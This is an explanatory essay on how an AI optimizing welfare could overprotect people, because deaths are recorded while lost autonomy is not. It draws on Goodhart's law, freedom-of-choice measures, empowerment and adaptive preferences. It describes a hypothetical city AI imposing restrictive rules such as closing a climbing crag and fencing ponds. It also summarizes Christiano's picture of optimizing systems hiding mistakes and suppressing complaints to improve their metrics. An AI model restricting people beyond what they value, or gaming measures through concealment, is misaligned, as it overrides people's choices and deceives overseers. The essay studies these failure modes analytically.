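# How Countable Harms Can Outweigh Lost Autonomy When an AI Optimizes Human Welfare

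## The claim and the ideas behind it

An AI system that works for human welfare has to consider both recorded harms, such as death and injury, and the loss of autonomy. Autonomy is a person's ability to direct their own life by their own values, with real options, including risky ones. Hospitals, police forces and insurers count deaths and injuries, but nobody keeps a comparable count of lost autonomy. One argument in AI safety (the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm) concludes from this difference that a powerful AI might protect people too much. It might stop them from driving or climbing mountains, because the lives saved appear in its data and most of the lost freedom doesn't. The argument applies even to an AI that fully understands that people care about running their own lives.

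Nearly every safety rule takes away some freedom, so "too much" protection needs a definition. Protection means reducing recorded harm, and overprotection means continuing past the point where the autonomy lost is worth more than the harm prevented. Many rules stop short of that point. Price and Vold, two Cambridge philosophers who have written about safety and autonomy under very powerful AI, count it as progress that people lost the freedom to keep slaves, to put children to work in factories and to smoke in restaurants.

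### The argument in four links

Imagine a city that hands its safety policy to an AI. The AI can restrict driving, climbing, diet and solitary travel. Its job is to make the residents' lives go as well as possible, and it knows that they value their autonomy. The argument that it will overprotect them goes like this:

1. The city can measure harm much better than it can measure lost autonomy.
2. The good with the better measurements gets more weight than it deserves.
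3. Strong optimization enlarges this error.
4. Past a certain point the city can buy more protection only with autonomy, so the residents pay for the error in autonomy.

The first link, measurement asymmetry, is the difference in how reliably anyone can observe, attribute and add up prevented harms compared with lost autonomy. If the AI closes a dangerous road, it can compare deaths before and after the closure, but it has no similar figure for the drives people would have enjoyed, because trips that nobody takes aren't recorded.

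The second link is about the AI's objective, the quantity it uses to choose actions. Misweighting means giving a value in the objective more or less weight than it deserves. Bad measurement could give autonomy too much weight if the designers compensate with a generous guess, so the argument needs a reason why the errors would tend to make the weight too low.

Strong optimization means seeking the highest value of an objective by searching very many plans or by using great power over the world. A city council that cares too little about autonomy but considers only five modest proposals can do no more damage than the worst of the five would cause. An AI that gives autonomy the same wrong weight, but can compare millions of combinations of rules and enforce any of them, can find the combination that prevents the last few deaths while sacrificing an enormous amount of autonomy.

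The fourth link depends on what economists would call a trade-off frontier, the set of achievable outcomes in which people can get more protection only by giving up some autonomy. A city that hasn't reached the frontier can save lives without restricting anyone, for example by spending money on street lighting, a rebuilt junction or faster ambulances. An AI with badly wrong weights would start with these improvements, and so would one with perfect weights. The two would choose differently once the improvements run out and saving the next life requires closing the climbing crag or forbidding people to hike alone.

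The argument needs all four links. If a city could always make people safer by installing more street lights, putting the wrong weight on autonomy would do no harm, and a weak optimizer with the wrong weight would impose only a few silly rules. The AI's four powers also differ somewhat. Drivers can kill strangers, whereas climbers, solo hikers and people who eat a lot of bacon mostly endanger themselves. So the worry about overprotection is clearest for climbing, diet and solitary travel, and much less clear for cars.

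### Where the idea comes from

The conclusion appeared in science fiction long before anyone argued for it. In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (Astounding Science Fiction, 1947), small black robots called humanoids arrive in a town and offer their services free. Their only rule, the Prime Directive, is to serve and obey, and guard men from harm. Underhill, who sells older and clumsier robots, tells one humanoid that he would rather run his own business and take care of himself. It answers that the Prime Directive makes that impossible. Later he drives through a stop light, and the humanoid that pulls him over tells him that driving is "much too dangerous for human beings" and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver.

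*Perfect Servants* (Stoddard, 2006) lists some of the later prohibitions. Underhill's wife may not cook, because kitchens contain sharp tools and hot surfaces, and she may not read novels, because novels are about unhappy people in dangerous situations. The humanoids operate on the brains of people who find these rules frustrating. Stoddard also points out that the Prime Directive requires essentially the same things as the Three Laws of Robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories, where robots are benign and useful servants. Two writers imagined opposite worlds from nearly the same instructions, which suggests that the wording of such a rule does not determine how much freedom people keep under it.

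Williamson told McCaffery (1991), in *An Interview with Jack Williamson*, that the story grew out of the mood just after the atomic bomb, when people began to fear that inventions made with the best intentions might end in disaster. He realized only much later that its emotional force came from his experience as a small child on a remote mountain ranch, where he had felt overprotected by adults he couldn't hate, because he loved them.

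The story, though, is an easier case than the one the four-link argument addresses. The Prime Directive contains no term for autonomy. The word "obey" might have protected it somewhat, but the duty to guard people overrides obedience. Machines like these would overprotect people even if they measured everything perfectly. The AI in the city gives autonomy some weight, though perhaps not enough, so showing that this ends badly takes more argument.

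The part about measurement owes more to *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend). Christiano starts with a voter called Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and keep whatever works. Someone who wants to help Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice can't proceed by trial and error, because no quick result shows whether the help succeeded. Christiano lists several pairs of this kind:

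- persuading someone, versus helping them figure out what's true
- improving someone's reported life satisfaction, versus helping them live a good life
- reducing reported crimes, versus preventing crime

Institutions already find the first half of each pair easier to pursue. Christiano claims that machine learning will widen this gap, because it can search a huge number of possible strategies and actions for whatever improves the measured result. He expects people to notice and fix bad measures for a while, until the system becomes too complicated for human reasoning to fix.

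These pairs don't quite fit the city. In each of them, the number is supposed to measure what people want, and the failure resembles fraud. Christiano's future police force drives down complaints by hiding its mistakes, suppressing the complaints themselves and giving citizens a false sense of security. The city's AI really does make residents safer, without any fraud, but they lose autonomy, a separate good that isn't measured. That arguably makes overprotection harder to expose than the failures Christiano describes, since an auditor who checked the city's death statistics would find them accurate.

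### Goodhart's law and its four variants

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what someone wants. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its goal once someone optimizes the proxy. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, said that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

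People now use the phrase for several different failures, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four of them. They imagine a regulator who cares about a goal G, which has some value in every possible state of the world. The regulator doesn't know enough to act on G directly, so they choose a proxy M and permit only the states where M is above a threshold. Raising the threshold amounts to optimizing harder. The safety examples below are new, but the four mechanisms are Manheim and Garrabrant's:

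- In regressional Goodhart, the proxy is the goal plus some noise, so whoever selects for a high proxy also selects for lucky noise. A city that gives a prize to the district with the fewest road deaths last year will partly reward good luck, and next year's figure will probably disappoint.
- In extremal Goodhart, optimization reaches unusual states where the proxy and the goal no longer go together. Across ordinary cities, fewer accidents may well go with happier residents, but a city where nobody may leave home unaccompanied would have very few accidents and a miserable population.
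- In causal Goodhart, the regulator's own intervention breaks the connection between proxy and goal. Safe factories tend to have few injury reports, but a manager who makes the reporting form longer gets fewer reports from machines that are exactly as dangerous as before.
- In adversarial Goodhart, other people with goals of their own take advantage of the regulator's proxy. If the city pays a bounty for every unsafe ladder that residents hand in, some residents will start building unsafe ladders.

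Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional kind unavoidable for any inexact measure, but in their simple model it is fairly harmless. A regulator who picks a state with a very high M will get a lower G than you would expect from its M, but on average still a higher G than if the regulator had picked a state without looking at M.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways extremal Goodhart can do damage. In the first, the regulator has learned a relationship that is roughly right in the range they have seen but wrong outside it. If the city's AI learned how restrictions affect people from places with a few mild ones, it might reasonably conclude that each new rule burdens residents very little, and then assume the same of the fiftieth rule. In the second, the relationship itself changes at some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds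 what it can handle. The city's equivalent might be a complaints line that can take only a hundred calls a day, and so registers a hundred whether a new rule infuriates a hundred people or ten thousand.

This gives the third link some general support. Manheim and Garrabrant say that the importance of Goodhart effects depends on how much power goes into optimizing the proxy, which is why they think the subject is especially critical for AI. In the city, the doubtful proxy is the AI's whole objective, protection and autonomy together, as a stand-in for what makes the residents' lives go well. The count of deaths is still a good measure of deaths. If the objective gives autonomy too little weight, that error isn't noise, and no adversary has to introduce it. Extremal Goodhart comes nearest to describing it, because the wrong weight does hardly any harm while the city still has junctions to rebuild,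 but a great deal once the city reaches the frontier.

### What it takes to represent autonomy correctly

The argument allows that the AI understands autonomy. A natural reply is that an AI which correctly represents autonomy will surely respect it. Whether the reply works depends on what "correctly represents" means, and it could mean any of these:

- The AI has the right concept. When it reasons about autonomy, it has in mind what people actually care about.
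- Its objective has the right weights. Autonomy counts for as much as it should when the AI chooses what to do.
- Its estimates are right. For each plan, it correctly predicts how much autonomy people would gain or lose.

If all of these hold, the argument has nothing to work on. Call a set of rules for the city a plan, p. Let S(p) be the protection that the plan provides and A(p) the autonomy that it leaves people, both relative to the city as it is today, and let w be the amount of protection that one unit of autonomy is worth. Then the true value of the plan is

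V(p) = S(p) + w × A(p)

The AI ranks plans by its own version of this formula. If its concept of A, its weight w and its estimates of S(p) and A(p) are all right, its score for every plan is exactly V(p). An AI that maximizes this score won't pick an overprotective plan. By the definition of overprotection, the city could have had a plan with somewhat less protection and enough extra autonomy to make V higher, and the AI would have given that plan a higher score. Searching harder doesn't bring the problem back, because adding plans to a list can't lower the best V on it. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, M and G are the same function, so there is no gap between them for optimization to widen. The same reasoning works for any formula in S and A, not just the simple sum, provided that the AI has the formula right.

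Someone might object to using a formula at all. They might argue that a city is never justified in forbidding adults to walk alone for their own good, however many lives the rule would save. On that view, autonomy isn't a quantity to trade against protection, and an AI that trades it at any exchange rate has the wrong concept of autonomy.

So something has to fail, and quite different failures can lead to the same bad decision. Suppose a proposed ban on climbing would provide 20 units of protection and destroy 30 units of autonomy, and one unit of autonomy is worth one unit of protection. The correct score is −10, so the AI should reject the ban.

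| What the AI gets wrong | Autonomy lost, as the AI sees it | Weight | Score of the ban | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 1 | 20 − 30 = −10 | No ban |
| The concept: it takes autonomy to be the number of sports on offer | 2 | 1 | 20 − 2 = +18 | Ban |
| The weight | 30 | 0.5 | 20 − 15 = +5 | Ban |
| The estimate: it expects most climbers to be just as happy with another sport | 12 | 1 | 20 − 12 = +8 | Ban |

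The three mistaken AIs look identical from the outside, but they need different repairs. Suppose the AI has underestimated what climbing means to people, and the city responds by raising the weight on autonomy to 1.7. This stops the ban, since 20 − 1.7 × 12 is slightly below zero. But suppose the AI has also correctly estimated that a seat belt law provides 15 units of protection and takes away 10 units of autonomy. The law is worth having, at +5, but with the new weight it scores 15 − 17 = −2, so the AI rejects it.

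An AI's concept of autonomy can be wrong in subtle ways. Price and Vold imagine machines that restrict people's options so skillfully that nobody notices, and they ask whether anyone wants to live in "a well-curated moral zoo". Their machines police people's morals, but the same concern applies to machines that protect people's physical safety. If an AI took autonomy to be the *feeling* of being free, it would not count unnoticed restrictions as a loss.

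Still, we can grant that the AI has the right concept of autonomy without weakening the argument. The concept is part of the AI's value model, its representation of what people value and how much. A system could vividly describe what a climber gets from a dangerous route, and even state correctly how much it matters, while its objective, which might come from the city's targets for reducing deaths, lets that knowledge have almost no effect on what it does. The error could then be in the weights or the estimates, and a shortage of good data about autonomy could distort either one.

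## Why deaths can be counted and lost autonomy resists counting

Suppose the city closes its climbing crag. Climbers used to make about 10,000 visits a year, and about one climber died there every ten years. Anyone trying to count both the deaths before the closure and the autonomy lost after it would find that they differ in six ways.

| | A death at the crag | Autonomy lost through the closure |
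|---|---|---|
| Discrete event | Someone dies on a particular day | Climbers do something else, on every day from then on |
| Agreed definition | Doctors hardly ever disagree about whether a person is dead | Philosophers disagree about what autonomy consists of |
| Register | The law requires a death certificate | Nobody files a report about a climb that didn't happen |
| Traceable cause | A coroner finds a fall or a broken hold | A woman who no longer climbs may blame the closure, her knees or her new baby |
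| Short delay | Death usually follows within hours | Skill and ambition fade over years |
| Common unit | One death, or the years of life lost | None |

These are differences of degree, since some deaths are hard to count and some losses of autonomy are easy to count. Air pollution kills people slowly, and doctors seldom write "air pollution" on a death certificate, so epidemiologists have to estimate those deaths statistically. But courts keep good records of the people they imprison, and licensing offices know exactly how many drivers they have banned. Losses of autonomy tend to be recorded when a legal procedure produces a document. An AI with broad powers could restrict people without any such procedure, for instance by cancelling the only bus to a climbing crag.

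The disagreement about definitions also has practical effects. *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* (Prunkl, 2023) compares official guidelines on AI, some of which call for protecting autonomy without defining it. Among the rest, a European Commission expert group wanted people to be free of unjustified coercion, deception and manipulation, while the OECD referred to a "capacity for human determination". Prunkl separates autonomy into two components. Agency is a person's ability to act on their values, which requires meaningful options. Authenticity means that those values are the person's own and don't come from manipulation or other distorting influences. Closing the crag reduces agency. Covertly persuading climbers that they never much liked climbing would damage authenticity, but it would not add an entry to a city's list of closed places.

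### A prevented death is an estimate

The table makes measuring safety look easier than it is. The city can observe deaths, but the benefit of a safety rule is the deaths it prevents, which nobody observes.

Say the city lowers its speed limits. Going by earlier years and the amount of traffic, its analysts expect 100 road deaths in the next year without the change. In fact 80 people die. So

prevented deaths = expected − observed = 100 − 80 = 20

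Suppose a city expects 100 road deaths in a year, introduces a speed limit, and records 80. No one can name the 20 people the limit saved, and the figure of 20 depends on a guess about how many people would have died without it. If petrol became expensive and people drove less, the right baseline might have been 90, and then the limit prevented only 10 deaths. The count also varies by chance. If road deaths are independent of each other, a city with a true average of 100 will record 80 or fewer in about one year in forty without changing anything. Even if the baseline is exactly right, a count of 80 is compatible with anything from about 0 to 37 prevented deaths.

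If the pattern holds for five years, with 500 deaths expected and 400 observed, the plausible range narrows to between 12 and 28 prevented deaths a year. The city can also compare its deaths with those in similar cities that kept their old limits. These comparisons work because the expected and observed deaths come from the same kind of register, which many cities have kept for decades.

Lost autonomy is counterfactual in the same way, so this can't be what distinguishes them. The city could put a counter on the gate of the crag. If it expected 10,000 visits and observed none, its estimate of lost visits would be at least as good as its estimate of lives saved. But the counter adds one for each visit, whether it is a mildly pleasant Sunday or the thing that someone has arranged their whole life around.

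Economists convert prevented deaths into money using the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. In practice, economists estimate this value from surveys and from the extra wages that workers demand for dangerous jobs. At $10 million per death, the speed limit's 20 prevented deaths are worth $200 million a year, which the city can compare with the cost of slower journeys.

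Applied consistently, this price can count against protection, although people sometimes take it as proof that cost-benefit analysis must favour protection. The crag has 10,000 visits a year and one death per 100,000 visits, so closing it prevents a tenth of a death per year, worth $1 million. At the same price, the risk on each visit is worth $100. Climbers who understand the risk, put the usual price on their own lives and go anyway must value the day at more than $100 above the best alternative. The closure therefore costs them more than $1 million a year. This leaves out their families and the rescue team, and some climbers surely underestimate the danger. Still, the method that prices the death also sets a minimum for the climbers' loss, and the city will overlook that loss only if it applies the method to deaths alone.

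The $100 is only a minimum. Economists can sometimes get a better estimate, for example by studying how far people travel to reach a crag. But this measures how much people want to climb, not the extent to which they run their own lives, which several fields have tried to measure directly.

### Counting the options

The simplest measure is the number of options a person has. Economists have a theorem about it, which appears in Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*. Call a list of options from which someone will get exactly one a menu. Pattanaik and Xu want to rank menus by how much freedom they offer, and they propose three axioms:

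- Any two menus with a single option offer equal freedom, because neither leaves anything to choose.
- A menu with two options offers more freedom than a menu with only one of the two.
- Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change how they rank against each other, and neither does removing an option that they share.

Only one consistent ranking satisfies all three, and it ranks menus by the number of options on them.

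For example, climbing alone offers as much freedom as swimming alone, so adding hiking to both makes {climbing, hiking} tie with {swimming, hiking}. Hiking alone also ties with cycling alone, so adding swimming to both makes {swimming, hiking} tie with {swimming, cycling}. Therefore {climbing, hiking} ties with {swimming, cycling}. By the same steps, any two menus of equal length tie. An extra option always adds freedom, so a longer menu offers more freedom than a shorter one.

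Counting options gives trivial ones as much weight as important ones. By this measure, residents become freer if the city closes the crag and opens two bingo halls. Pattanaik and Xu call the counting principle "naive". Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, looks for the axiom responsible by weakening the others. If an extra option need only not reduce freedom, the only other ranking that becomes possible is one in which all menus tie. If we also drop the rule about removing shared options, rankings that count options up to some maximum and ignore the rest become possible too. None of these can distinguish climbing from bingo. The problem comes from the axiom that all single options are equal, which amounts to assuming that nobody knows anything about their quality.

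Using people's preferences to repair the measure, and judging a menu by its best option, creates a different problem. Foster illustrates it with Jill, a new graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering. If only the best option matters, she loses nothing when every other career disappears. An AI that could predict everyone's choices could then abolish all the alternatives without lowering measured freedom.

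So perhaps a good measure should count the options that some reasonable person might choose. Amartya Sen, an economist who has written a great deal about freedom, gives the example of a second car that is like the first except for a defective gearbox, and it seems right that such a car adds nothing. Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, build a measure along these lines. They call an option essential if removing it from the menu would reduce the person's freedom. To compare two menus, they pool the options and see which menu contributes more of the essential ones. But the resulting ranking can go in a circle. Here is their counterexample, with vehicles in place of their letters:

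- Three cars with different faults beat a train and a bicycle, by three essential options to two.
- The train and the bicycle beat one sound car, by two to one.
- The sound car beats the three faulty cars by one to nil, because nobody would choose a faulty car with a sound one on offer.

An AI told to provide the menu with the most freedom could never settle on one of these.

The difficulty may come from the idea of freedom of choice itself rather than from any particular formula for measuring it. Gustafsson (2019), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, sets out five conditions that each look plausible but can't all be true. An example with three jobs shows the contradiction. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a dull, well-paid job is better than an interesting, badly paid one, so an offer of both gives someone better freedom of choice than an offer of the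 dull job alone. Adding an interesting, well-paid job can't make their freedom of choice worse. Nobody would now want either of the original jobs, so withdrawing those two takes away no valuable freedom. The interesting, well-paid job alone must therefore offer better freedom of choice than the dull job alone, even though neither situation offers any choice. Gustafsson concludes that freedom of choice isn't valuable for its own sake, though he accepts that it usually helps people get better outcomes. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to give up one of the conditions, and a measure of freedom will depend on which one.

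### Empowerment

Researchers who study artificial agents have a measure that doesn't need a list of preferences. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce it by asking whether you would rather own a corkscrew or not. Most people say yes, even with no bottle to open, since it is good to be prepared. Empowerment is meant to capture this. It measures how much an agent *could* influence what it will later perceive, whether or not it ever uses that influence. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) gives the version for a sequence of n actions, which in slightly simplified notation is

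E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

where s is the present situation, A is the sequence of actions and S′ is what the agent perceives after the last of them. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing A would reduce someone's uncertainty about S′, in bits. The maximum runs over all the ways of choosing the actions, with whatever probabilities. When chance plays no part, this reduces to something simple. If the agent can bring about k outcomes that it can tell apart, its empowerment is log₂ k.

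Imagine a person on a grid of squares who can move up, down, left or right, or stay put, and who looks around after two moves.

| Where the person stands | Squares within reach | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Against a long wall | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| In a corner | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| Locked in a single square | 1 | 0 bits |

The order seems right, and the locked room correctly scores zero. Suppose the city then closes one square of the open ground, at the edge of the person's reach. Twelve squares remain, and empowerment falls to 3.58 bits. Although empowerment is a more sophisticated measure, the problem from the bingo hall example remains, because the loss is 0.12 bits whether the closed square holds the summit of a mountain or part of a car park.

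Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that this error can be arbitrarily large. In their example, a person has one of four goals and three moves to reach it. One machine gives the person a board of seven switches unrelated to the goals and blocks the goals themselves. Another freezes the switches and lets the person attain whichever goal they hold. The useless board scores 9 bits and the useful machine 3.70, and adding switches and moves widens the gap. The alternative they examine measures how likely a person would be to attain each goal on a list. This ranks the two machines correctly, but somebody has to write the list, and if it omitted climbing, the closure of the crag would count as no loss.

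Empowerment also partly measures survival, which complicates its use in judging overprotection. Salge and colleagues equate zero empowerment with the agent's death, so a rule that keeps people alive raises their future empowerment. That isn't exactly a mistake, since dead people can't direct anything, but an AI that used empowerment as its measure of autonomy could count a ban on climbing as both a loss of autonomy, because it removes a choice, and a gain, because it prevents deaths.

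Empowerment is also hard to calculate outside toy worlds. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) describes it as notoriously demanding to compute, so researchers usually approximate it. These researchers work with simulated agents whose possible actions they know, while anyone measuring it across a city would first have to list the futures open to each resident.

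### Asking people

Psychologists measure autonomy more directly, by asking people how they feel. Most of their questionnaires are based on Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory, which holds that people need autonomy, competence and good relationships to thrive. One common questionnaire, the Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale, has 24 items, eight of which concern autonomy. Respondents rate from 1 to 5 how true it is, for example, that they feel a sense of choice in what they do, or that their days feel like a string of obligations.

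These scales are reasonably reliable. Psychologists often measure reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which is near 1 when the answers to related items rise and fall together. For short autonomy scales, it is typically around 0.7 to 0.8. With an alpha of 0.75, the random error in one person's score is about half a standard deviation, which is too much for judging an individual, but the error nearly disappears in the average of 10,000 people. A city could therefore use such a scale to find out whether its residents felt freer this year than last.

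A citywide welfare survey might not detect the closure of a climbing crag. Suppose 1% of residents climb, and the closure lowers each climber's score by a full standard deviation, which would be a large psychological effect. The city's average would fall by a hundredth of a standard deviation, which is about the size of the sampling error in a survey of 10,000 people. The city could survey climbers separately, but only if it already suspected that the closure had harmed them. An AI that made a thousand small rules, each badly affecting a different 1% of residents, would have to work out which group to survey for each rule.

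The scales also measure a narrower kind of autonomy than the city needs to consider. In self-determination theory, people act autonomously when they willingly endorse what they do, even if they are following a rule. A former climber who thinks the closure was wise may well score as high as before, which seems fair, but so may a resident who has never heard of the crag and would have loved it. Even with excellent survey data, the city would still not know how many deaths it would be worth accepting to raise the average from 3.7 to 3.8.

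### People who stop wanting what they lost

A more serious problem with asking people is that the restriction may change their answers. Adaptive preferences are those that people adjust to fit the options they have, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. In the first year after the closure, the climbers may be furious. After ten years, most of them have taken up something else and say they don't miss the crag, and a child born after the closure doesn't miss it either, so the survey scores recover even though the crag is still shut.

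Something similar happens with health. A review of one of Sen's books in The New York Review of Books describes two Indian states, Bihar and Uttar Pradesh, where life expectancy is very low but people report astonishingly little illness. People who have rarely experienced good health may not think of minor ailments as illness. A government with only these self-reports might conclude that the two states were in excellent condition, but the death records show otherwise. Autonomy has no equivalent of death records, so if people's reports of it become inaccurate, nothing else in the city's data will reveal the error.

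Not all such changes are hidden damage. Plenty of people who resented smoking bans later quit and were glad they did. Some former climbers will have found something they like as much, so their loss has shrunk and the survey is right about them. From the outside, these people look the same as those who have resigned themselves. Prunkl, following the philosopher John Christman, argues that telling them apart requires finding out whether people endorse their decisions after reflecting on them critically, because their behaviour alone can't show this. A city could do this with a few hundred long interviews. Doing it for every resident and every rule would be strange and rather intrusive, and even then people would be reflecting with the values they have now.

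Some parts of autonomy are easier to measure than others. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) examine how relying on AI systems when making decisions affects people. They divide autonomy within a field of work into skilled competence, the ability to make informed judgments in that field, and authentic value-formation, the ability to develop one's own values about it. Competence can decline with disuse, as mental arithmetic did after the calculator, but a test will show the decline. One study they cite found that students who had used an AI tool to write feedback on each other's work wrote worse feedback once the tool was removed. The city could also test whether its former climbers can still climb.

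Changes in values are harder to see. Buijsman and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society with the help of a language model biased towards one answer. Their posts, and the opinions they gave afterwards, tended to follow the model's bias. Only 10% of participants noticed the bias when it agreed with their existing view, and 30% when it didn't. This is modest evidence, because influencing an opinion in one writing session is very different from changing someone's deepest values. But it suggests that people can fail to notice an influence on their own opinions, and surveys rely entirely on what people report. Buijsman and colleagues add that lost values are much harder to restore than lost skills, because the person now holds competing values and may resist going back.

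### Challenge and meaning

Even a perfect measure of autonomy would leave out two other goods that protection can destroy. One is challenge. A climber wants to reach the top by a route she might fail on, so a cable car wouldn't give her what she came for. Most records of how people are doing count the ingredients of challenge, such as falls, bad nights, exhaustion and abandoned attempts, as harms to reduce. The amount of challenge also depends on the person, since a route that terrifies a beginner can be easy for an expert, so an AI can't judge it from the route alone. The competence items in the psychologists' questionnaires don't solve this, because someone who does easy things all day may truthfully report feeling capable.

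Meaning is even harder to observe, partly because a person can lose it without being restricted. For example, a volunteer in the mountain rescue team doesn't climb, so the closure forbids her nothing. She has the same rights and skills as before, and on a questionnaire about choice and obligation she may report having more free time. But people no longer fall off the crag, so nobody needs her to rescue them. The city will record this as a success, and in one respect it is. She may take several years to work out what she has lost, and by then she probably won't connect it with the closure.

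## How poor measurement of autonomy lowers its weight in decisions

At least four processes could make badly measured autonomy count for too little: rounding, crowding out, learning from noisy data, and incentives. They work differently, so a fix for one can fail to address another.

### Losses too small to record

Suppose the city's AI proposes 1,000 small restrictions, such as fencing a pond or closing a footpath at dusk. Each one adds 0.002 units of protection and removes 0.005 units of autonomy, and the two units are worth the same. The city can't detect a loss of autonomy smaller than 0.01 units, so its analysts record smaller losses as zero.

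| | One restriction | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Protection gained | +0.002 | +2 |
| Autonomy lost | −0.005 | −5 |
| True value | −0.003 | −3 |
| Value in the city's records | +0.002 | +2 |

Every one of these restrictions does more harm than good, but on paper every one is worth having.

The protection from a single fence is even smaller than the loss of autonomy, but the analysts still count it because all deaths go into one register. They can see what the 1,000 restrictions did together and credit each with its share. The bias arises because they add up protection across all the restrictions but test autonomy one restriction at a time. If they also compared residents' autonomy before and after the whole programme, they would find the loss of 5. If they instead ignored small effects on both protection and autonomy, the restrictions would score zero and the city would have no reason to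 adopt them.

Imprecise measurement alone wouldn't cause this. Suppose the analysts recorded whatever their survey gave for each restriction, with a typical random error of 0.01, twice the size of the loss itself. Each figure would be unreliable, but the errors would mostly cancel in the total, which would be −5, give or take about 0.3. Rounding does more damage than random error because it always errs in the same direction. Analysts can also round a loss to zero by accident, as when one reports that a restriction had "no statistically significant effect" on autonomy and a colleague reads this as "no effect".

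An AI that relies on these records would reject a single big restriction that adds 2 units of protection and removes 3 of autonomy, since the analysts would record that loss in full. But it would adopt the 1,000 small ones, which together add the same protection and remove 5 units of autonomy, because each loss is recorded as zero. Raising the official weight on autonomy doesn't help, because the weight is multiplied by those zeros. Assessing restrictions in groups does, because even three of them together remove 0.015 units, which the city can detect.

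### Numbers crowd out words

In the rounding example, the analysts try to put a number on autonomy, but analysts often have a number for one consideration and only a prose description of another. Laurence Tribe, a law professor, argued in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971) that the number will then get more weight than it deserves. He was objecting to a proposal by Michael Finkelstein and William Fairley to have expert witnesses show jurors how to combine evidence using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability in light of new evidence.

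Finkelstein and Fairley imagined a woman whose body turns up in a ditch. Her boyfriend had quarrelled violently with her the night before, and the knife has a palm print like his, of a kind that one person in a thousand has. A juror who thought it 25% likely that he used the knife, before hearing about the print, should now think

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.001 × 0.75) = 0.997

Tribe noticed what this calculation leaves out. A killer might wear gloves or wipe the handle, and someone might have framed the boyfriend. If we give the killer a 10% chance of leaving no matching print, and an innocent boyfriend a 10% chance of having been framed, the answer becomes

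(0.9 × 0.25) / (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.101 × 0.75) = 0.75

Almost all of the change comes from the chance of a frame-up, which is a guess. If only one person in a million had such a print, the answer would still be 0.75, so the print's exact rarity hardly matters once the formula includes the guess. Tribe suspected that Finkelstein and Fairley had missed the frame-up because it was hard to fit into their mathematics. He called this a familiar syndrome: "If you can't count it, it doesn't exist." He concluded that a jury with numbers for only some of the important factors may well make more mistakes than a jury with no numbers.

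This argument may not apply to the city's AI, because Tribe restricted it to trials. In footnotes, he allows that the bias need not appear where people can examine and improve a method over time, and that a professional body with enough skill and time could overcome it. An AI that can compare millions of plans is much more like the professional body than a jury, and can presumably keep track of two guesses of 10%. However, Tribe (1984) later made a similar complaint about professionals in *Seven Deadly Sins of Straining the Constitution Through a Pseudo-Scientific Sieve*, criticizing the US Supreme Court for using cost-benefit reasoning that focuses on tangible effects and leaves out intangible ones.

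People can do this to themselves without a courtroom or employer. David Manheim, one of the two researchers who described the four variants of Goodhart's law, gives a personal example in Ribbonfarm's *Overpowered Metrics Eat Underspecified Goals*. He used Twitter without a very definite goal and drifted towards whatever raised his numbers. When he linked to his work, adding a picture of an interesting quotation greatly increased "engagement". He then found that people were clicking on the picture *instead of* the link, so the higher number meant fewer readers. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) blames part of the general problem on cost, since existing data are cheaper than new data.

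Regulators have known about the problem for a long time. Robinson explains in *Guidance Is Not Enough* that US federal agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major rules since 1993. The executive order that requires this, quoted by McCabe (2026) in *EPA’s new way of evaluating pollution rules hands deregulators a sledgehammer*, tells agencies to include effects that are "difficult to quantify, but nevertheless essential to consider". The White House budget office issues guidance on the analysis, called Circular A-4. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the office's 2023 revision deleted a statement that relying on a seriously incomplete dollar figure could mislead, but kept a warning that such a figure might not adequately summarize a rule's net benefits.

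Analysts can also use a more practical tool, break-even analysis, to find how large the missing quantity would have to be to reverse the decision. For the closure of the climbing crag, the break-even value is $100 per lost visit, so the city only needs to know whether a visit is worth more than that. If the figure were $3 or $30,000, nearly everyone would agree on the answer. At $100 they might disagree, but they would at least be considering autonomy.

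Crowding out can also work against protection. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a dollar value on the deaths and illnesses that its rules on ozone and fine particles prevent, but kept estimating what the rules cost businesses. Under the previous president, the agency had estimated that its proposed rule on fine particles would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths by 2032, with as much as $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA says it will stop calculating healthcare savings from key air pollution* (2026). The EPA said the old estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision", as quoted in Hirji's *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits*. A former EPA official replied that the agency could have published a range.

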